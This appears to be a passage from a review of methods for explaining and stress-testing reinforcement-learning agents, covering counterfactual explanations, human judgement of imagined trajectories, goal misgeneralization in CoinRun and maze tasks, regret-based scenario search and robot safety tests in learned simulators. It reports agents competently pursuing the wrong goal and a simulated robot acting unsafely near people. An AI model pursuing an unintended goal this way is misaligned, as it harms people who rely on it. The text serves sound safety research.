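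Identifying an agent's goal is harder. Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for the usual score, which favours eating blue ghosts, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five game states for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Those who saw no counterfactual states identified an average of 0.8 of the three strategies. The average rose to 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the translation method.

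The translation method's advantage over no explanation was significant, but the groups may have differed in diligence. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the translation group, including those who never looked at the counterfactual states, but kept all 30 in the control group.

Better understanding did not lead to better choices. When participants chose an agent to play for them, either to score points or to survive longer, the groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowing the game. For example, people often assume the agent that survives longest will score most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

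The RACCER study had a similar result. Participants who saw reachable counterfactual states later predicted the agents' actions with 76.2% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for those who saw translated ones (p = 0.0185). Both groups then chose between an agent that avoids heavily penalised actions and one that finishes quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. The study had no group without explanations, so the prediction scores can't be used to tell how much either method helped.

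### Looking for errors in an agent's predicted futures

Counterfactual states don't show which part of an agent is faulty. A human-readable planner gives more direct evidence because it uses its predictions to choose actions. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such an agent for Tug of War, the strategy game in which Lin and colleagues tested their feature predictions.

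Each round, the agent considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's, and a learned model predicts the state that follows each pair. The agent then considers five more of its own actions and three of its opponent's from each predicted state. This produces 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures two rounds ahead, each with an estimated chance of winning. The model predicts base health, troop numbers and buildings directly, so people can read its predictions without decoding a hidden state.

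Three of the system's developers and two of its designers spent about four hours looking for errors in games the agent had lost. They concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and on moments when the estimates varied widely between actions. Among the errors they found were these:

- A damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type called immortals but no building to produce them.
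- The number of soldiers in one lane depended on purchases in the other lane.
- The agent predicted the loss of its base, which ends the game, but continued to the next round and gave itself some chance of winning.

Once people had noticed an error, they could describe it as a general rule and use a script to find more cases. One script searched the predicted futures for rising base health and found it in the last decision before defeat in four of six lost games. This division of labour is sensible because people are good at recognising absurd predictions, and a script can check thousands of futures for the same error.

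Lam and colleagues suggest further training on situations with badly damaged bases, which were rare late in training because the agent usually won. They did not test this remedy or check whether the false predictions caused the defeats. One could hold the base's health constant wherever the model predicts a rise, rerun the search and see whether the agent picks another move. If it doesn't, correcting the model probably would not have saved that game.

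The people in this study had built the agent, so they knew what to look for. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the US Army's debriefing procedure for training exercises so that people without such knowledge could assess an agent. In their qualitative study, participants used the agent's predicted futures to show that some of its predictions were false.

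In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then compared people who followed the procedure with people who did not. The 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. All saw the same predicted futures from two moments of a Tug of War game. These predictions contained ten known errors, five in the predicted states and five in the estimated chances of winning. For example, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine but only 0.1% if it bought two.

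Participants had to say what the agent had done and why, and what they would change. They also had to finish examining one predicted future before moving to the next.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known error | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant. But people who followed the procedure still missed more than three quarters of the errors, although the researchers had exaggerated some that were hard to see. Most reports did not match a known error, and a developer would have to check every report. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real weaknesses that were not on the list.

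Both groups saw the predicted futures, so the study measures the benefit of the procedure rather than of seeing those futures. It shows that seeing an agent's predictions is not enough for most people to find the faults in them. Khanna and colleagues compare finding a fault to identifying a disease, which is necessary for a cure but may not be sufficient.

### Correcting an agent by judging imagined behaviour

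Another approach skips the diagnosis. People watch imagined behaviour and say whether it is acceptable, and the agent learns from their answers. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. It addresses the case where nobody has written down a reward function but a person can recognise good and bad behaviour. It works as follows:

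1. A world model learns from recorded behaviour, which can come from random actions.
2. The computer generates imagined trajectories.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels. Together they form the reward model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. A planner uses the world model and the reward model to choose actions in the real environment.

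Suppose good steps are worth 1, neutral ones 0 and unsafe ones −5. If the reward model gives a step a 70% chance of being good, 10% neutral and 20% unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. The planner will tend to avoid that step until further labels resolve the uncertainty.

Labels take time, so ReQueST looks for trajectories from which it can learn most. It generates four kinds:

- those on which the networks in the reward model disagree
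- those with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal bad behaviour that the model mistakes for good
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- those least like the trajectories already labelled

The high-reward trajectories are the most useful for catching faults before deployment. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal region near the corner where it started. Reward models trained by ordinary methods wrongly gave high reward for continuing past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST can show a person this overshoot in an imagined trajectory, and the person's label corrects the reward model. The deployed planner uses the same reward model, so the correction affects what the agent does.

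The search for useful trajectories can produce ones that make no sense. To limit this, ReQueST maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the world model)

A large λ keeps trajectories realistic, while a λ of 0 lets the computer place the agent almost anywhere.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users, programs that label every step correctly. In the task with the goal region, training started near the goal, but the test started in the opposite corner, close to a trap. Ordinary methods rarely reached the trap in training, detected none of the unsafe states, and produced agents that failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

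The researchers designed this task so that a λ of 0 would work best. The imagined agent could then appear in the trap without travelling there, so the result shows the value of asking about unfamiliar states more than that of realistic rollouts. A car-racing game provides better evidence for rollouts, because ReQueST also beat the ordinary methods there and did best when every imagined step had to follow from the world model's predictions. A real person would also find unrealistic images of a racetrack hard to judge.

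### Evidence of corrected behaviour

The racing and navigation experiments corrected the agents' behaviour, but no people took part. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with human contractors, who supplied all the data. The agent had to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, seen in first person. Its world model learned from safe human trajectories, so nobody had to cause accidents to train it. The finished agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

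Of the studies in this section, this is the clearest case of human judgements of imagined behaviour making a real agent act better. It is not evidence that explanations lead to repairs, because the contractors did not need to know why the agent did anything, and they helped train a new agent rather than correct a faulty one.

*Ctrl-World* (2025) comes closer to repair because it starts from an existing robot policy. The policy acts inside a world model, where reworded instructions or new starting positions vary its behaviour. People judge which imagined attempts succeed, and the policy trains further on those. They must recognise false successes, because training on them would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. The volunteers who watched imagined robot videos in the previous section often missed them.

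People can also explain their judgements, and a reason can contain information that a bare preference lacks. If someone prefers a trajectory "because the other one passes too close to the edge", a designer knows that the edge mattered and not, say, the speed. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trains a reward model on people's preferences between imagined trajectories and their reasons for those preferences. The paper names ReQueST as the closest earlier method, but notes that ReQueST keeps generating new trajectories and requiring more labels as the reward model improves.

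Those are the person's reasons, and the agent's may still differ. A reward model can learn to penalise edges while the policy learns to avoid them only in familiar places. To test whether explanations help with repairs, researchers could give two groups of developers the same faulty agent and the same amount of time. One group would have what-if rollouts and the other only ordinary recordings. Researchers would then compare how well the repaired agents perform in situations that neither group has seen.

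## Searching for wrongly learned goals before deployment

Before releasing an agent, developers have to decide which situations to test it in. The choice matters most if the agent has learned the wrong goal, because it may still behave perfectly in every familiar situation. What-if rollouts could help, since a computer can run thousands of them from altered starting points and pick out those in which the agent competently does the wrong thing.

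### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent instead dies, gets stuck or moves aimlessly, the paper calls this a failure of capability generalization.

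Langosco and colleagues' best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent learned to cope with new obstacles. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

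The reward function was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not favor learning to get the coin over learning to go right.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's result therefore doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek coins, since its small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

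"Go right" is also only one guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 runs and carried on through it every time. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a test with 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. A single training process had therefore given the same agent two different wrong goals.

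### What random testing can find

Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 starting states. The probability of seeing at least one failure in n random rollouts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 10% after 100 rollouts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after about 3,000. If 3,000 rollouts produce no failures, they only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A robot fleet making a million trips a year could still fail about 1,000 times a year.

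The failure is harder to find in CoinRun. If 1 level in 1,000 has a moved coin and the agent still gets that coin 59% of the time, a tester will see the agent miss it in only 1 of about 2,400 levels. The tester would need about 7,300 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. If the tester draws only from the original training levels, where the coin never moves, no number of rollouts is enough. A tester who thinks of moving the coin, however, has a 96% chance of seeing a miss within six levels.

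### Turning the search into an optimisation

A search tries to find such a change when nobody has thought of it. It can do this by looking for scenarios with a high value of

score(x) = best possible return in x − policy's return in x − λ × uncertainty(x)

A scenario x consists of a starting state and any events the search controls, such as when an enemy appears. The first two terms give the regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved. Both must use the intended reward, which in CoinRun is 10 points for touching the coin. The policy's return comes from rollouts in a simulator or world model. One can measure uncertainty as the spread in returns predicted by an ensemble of world models, and λ sets its weight.

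In CoinRun, the search could start with ordinary levels, move an object or add an enemy, run the policy, keep the levels with the highest scores and repeat. With λ = 1, it might compare these four:

| Scenario | Best possible return | Policy's return | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Coin at the end, behind two enemies | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
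| Coin halfway, in a strange landscape | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The level with the ledge comes first, and its rollouts show the agent passing the coin and running to the wall. In the level with two enemies, the agent often dies on the way to the coin, which is a failure of capability. The score doesn't distinguish this from a wrongly learned goal, so someone has to watch the rollouts or check whether the agent did well at some other simple goal.

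Langosco and colleagues propose a formal version of this check. It compares a trajectory's probability under agents that pursue some goal with its probability under arbitrary policies. In a small grid, the check gave a 99.99% probability that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

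The uncertainty penalty keeps the search away from scenarios that the model cannot predict, but it can also make the search miss the failure. With λ = 4, the ledge's score falls to 9 − 12 = −3, and the search selects the ordinary level in which nothing goes wrong. This is a serious drawback because scenarios that separate two goals are usually rare in the training data, and world models tend to be uncertain about rare scenarios. Developers could list scenarios with a large gap and high uncertainty separately and try them in the real environment instead of discarding them.

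The penalty may also fail to remove false alarms. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examines planners that search a world model for actions leading to a goal. Longer searches sometimes ended in plans that exploited the model's errors and failed in the simulator. None of the scores tested reliably separated these plans from successful ones. A search for an agent's failures optimises against a world model in much the same way, so some of the failures it finds will probably exist only in the model.

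### Searching for revealing states

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for single states instead of whole rollouts. They train a generative model on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to turn a list of 100 numbers into a picture of the game. The training gives extra weight to the parts of the screen the agent is most sensitive to, and penalises pictures that change the agent's response. They then automatically adjust the 100 numbers until the picture shows a chosen kind of state, such as one in which even the agent's best action has a low Q-value.

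In the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states in which the agent gave a high value to a particular action. For every action they tried, many of these states showed the oxygen almost used up. The only sensible action then is to surface, so the agent had apparently not learned what low oxygen means. Ordinary runs of the game confirmed that the agent died mainly of suffocation.

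Rupprecht and colleagues also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They then generated 16 states with low expected reward. The pictures contained traffic lights, other cars and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid people. When they moved it to a second environment, where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, it ran them over.

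This is a good example of a search followed by confirmation, but it depended on someone noticing what was missing from 16 pictures. That was presumably easier for researchers who had built both environments. The search also uses the agent's own value estimates, which would not have helped in CoinRun because the critic there ignored the coin. A search for low values would not have favored levels in which the agent misses the coin. The regret score avoids this problem by using the intended reward.

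When people can read a policy, they may suspect that it has learned the wrong goal without having to search for evidence. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, in a grid where the goal and some lava never move. The tree solves that grid, but anyone who reads the tree can see that the agent has not learned the general task of reaching the goal. The researchers then built test grids with the goal and lava in other places.

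### Explaining a learned reward function

If the reward function was learned from people's behaviour, it may be wrong before the agent starts training. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) search for pairs of trajectories that show what such a function rewards. In their example, a car that drives straight receives a reward of 4, while one that swerves from the same starting point receives 2. A viewer can infer that the function probably penalises swerving.

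The search rates each pair of trajectories on six criteria, including how much their rewards differ, how similar they are and how short they are. The better of two algorithms builds a tree of possible alternatives. The other makes three moves that depart from the original trajectory and then lets the policy continue.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a player rescues seven people from a burning building. They learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations, then trained a neural network to stand in for a human viewer. For each of 800 pairs, the network received the rewards and 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the distance to the nearest person. It then predicted the rewards for trajectories it had not seen. The predictions correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variance. The network learned most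 from pairs produced by the tree search and much less from random pairs.

A person would see far fewer than 800 pairs, but might learn more from each. Wehner and colleagues tested no people and only one reward function, so the result gives little idea of how well the method would work in practice. The method would also find nothing wrong in CoinRun, where the reward function was right but the policy was wrong.

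### When the world model puts the coin back

A developer can expose a false alarm by repeating the scenario in the real environment. Missed failures are worse because nothing prompts anyone to check. Suppose that a world model learns from the same CoinRun levels as the agent, so that it has only ever seen the coin beside the end wall. Someone then edits the starting image to put the coin halfway. The model might continue in any of these ways:

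| World model's prediction | Policy's predicted return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The coin stays halfway and earns points only if the agent touches it | 1 | 9 |
| The coin disappears, and another appears at the end | 10 | 0 |
| The coin stays halfway, but the agent earns the points at the wall | 10 | 0 |

In the last two cases, the search finds no failure because the world model's error hides the agent's. The uncertainty penalty may not reveal the world model's error, because the models in an ensemble trained on the same levels may all make it. The second case resembles the maze error that Hansen and Wang observed, where a world model replaced unfamiliar walls with ones from training. In the third, the reward predictor would have made the same mistake as Langosco and colleagues' critic.

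Several precautions reduce this risk. Developers can rule out the third error by scoring rollouts with a hand-written rule, such as whether the agent's position ever overlapped the coin's. They can detect the second error by editing a few starting states in the real game and checking that the world model predicts what actually happens. They can also search directly for the world model's errors. *Where World Models Break* (2026) uses a limited number of trials to look for valid starting states and opening moves after which the model's predictions are reproducibly wrong. A search that treats different kinds of change separately seemed to help most when those changes had distinct meanings and affected one another. Standard search methods remained competitive in simpler settings.

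Broader data would help the world model, but it would help the agent too. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Developers who know to move the coin can therefore train on such levels. A search is more useful for differences that nobody has considered. To find these, the world model needs data from outside the agent's training, such as videos of many other scenes.

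### Putting the search inside training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the search part of training. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in only 1 level in 1,000. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal can come within 0.001 of the best possible average, and training may stop before closing such a small gap.

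In minimax regret training, a program called the adversary chooses the levels, looking for those where the agent's regret is highest, while the agent learns to minimize that highest regret. If the agent ignores moved coins, the adversary supplies more levels with moved coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's average return on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

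In one experiment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to look for the cheese instead of going to the corner only when about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version, which edits levels and is given the best possible return in each, was robust in all three games tested, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. When no such levels existed at the start, training could still succeed if the edits could create them.

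Knowing the best possible return was important. In another game, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Chests are plentiful in most training levels, so the mouse may learn to collect keys for their own sake. When the editing method estimated the best possible return from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable and misled the adversary. A search before deployment would have the same difficulty in any task where the best possible return is unknown.

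The approach also requires correct rewards in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a possible source of levels, but a model that always puts the cheese back in the corner would leave the adversary no unusual levels to find.

### Safety tests in learned simulators

Robotics provides the most direct evidence on whether tests in a learned simulator predict real behaviour. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see as its arms move. The robot's policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Because the generator was first trained on a large and varied collection of videos, it can depict objects missing from the robot's own data. The team used an image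 editor to add such objects to the starting scene.

The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy. In familiar scenes, the predicted success rates were too low but ranked the versions accurately. For the strongest version, the researchers also compared predicted and real success rates under four kinds of change to the scene: a new background, a small distracting object, a large distracting object, and a new object to handle. The correlation was 0.86, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few conditions.

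The videos also revealed a failure like the one in CoinRun. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana. The team found that the policy often steered towards a familiar object when the instruction named an unfamiliar one. They describe this as a failure to follow instructions, but the robot also moved competently towards the wrong target, and the failure became visible only after someone edited the scene.

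For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When asked to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour, which confirms that a learned simulator can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. However, the team doesn't report how many predicted hazards didn't actually occur or how many real ones the simulator missed. The simulator also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and it could not show accidents that take longer than eight seconds to develop.

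*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses anomaly detection to predict how well a robot's policy will perform in unusual conditions, based on runs in normal ones. The method has a statistical guarantee on how often it raises false alarms, but it doesn't simulate the robot's behaviour, so it can't show what the robot would do in those conditions.

Other work on learned simulators mostly concerns how well a policy performs its task. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real evaluations. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their simulator preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble generating realistic interactions with objects. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes such predictions as useful for ranking policies, even though simulated success rates do not always match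 real ones.

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still miss rare accidents. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real trials, and a simulator predicts 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between the predicted and real success rates is exactly 1. Now suppose the best policy also injures someone in 1 of every 1,000 real trials but never does so in simulation. Counting those trials as failures would lower its real success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the correlation would hardly change.

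*WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore provides a test more relevant to safety by running the same policies in a world model and in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. It compares the types of failure, the stages at which they occur, and the conditions under which policies switch from success to failure. The last comparison is especially important in a search for wrongly learned goals, which has to find the conditions under which the agent's behaviour changes.

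### What a clean search does and does not license

If a search finds a failure and the developers reproduce it in the real environment, they know that the policy behaves wrongly there, even if the agent never used the world model and the rest of the model is inaccurate. Reproducing the failure does not establish why the agent behaved that way, as the experiment with the permeable wall showed.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often it would have found a wrong goal if there were one. Developers can estimate this by running the search on agents that they have deliberately trained to pursue wrong goals. Suppose they initially think that there is a 20% chance that their agent has learned a wrong goal:

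| Share of wrong goals that the search detects | Chance of a wrong goal after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

If the world model always puts the coin back, the last row applies, even after a million rollouts. The measured detection rate is also probably too high, because developers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

A clean search therefore shows only that a search of known strength found no failure among a stated set of scenarios. It does not give a failure rate in deployment, because the search deliberately picks unusual scenarios. To estimate that rate, developers need random samples from the conditions the agent will meet, and the upper limit of about 3 in n applies only if the simulator reproduces the relevant failures.

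A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the agent has learned the intended goal. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places in a maze. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases). A search that only moved the yellow line around would have found nothing wrong, because the agent's preference for colour over shape showed only when the two were on different objects.
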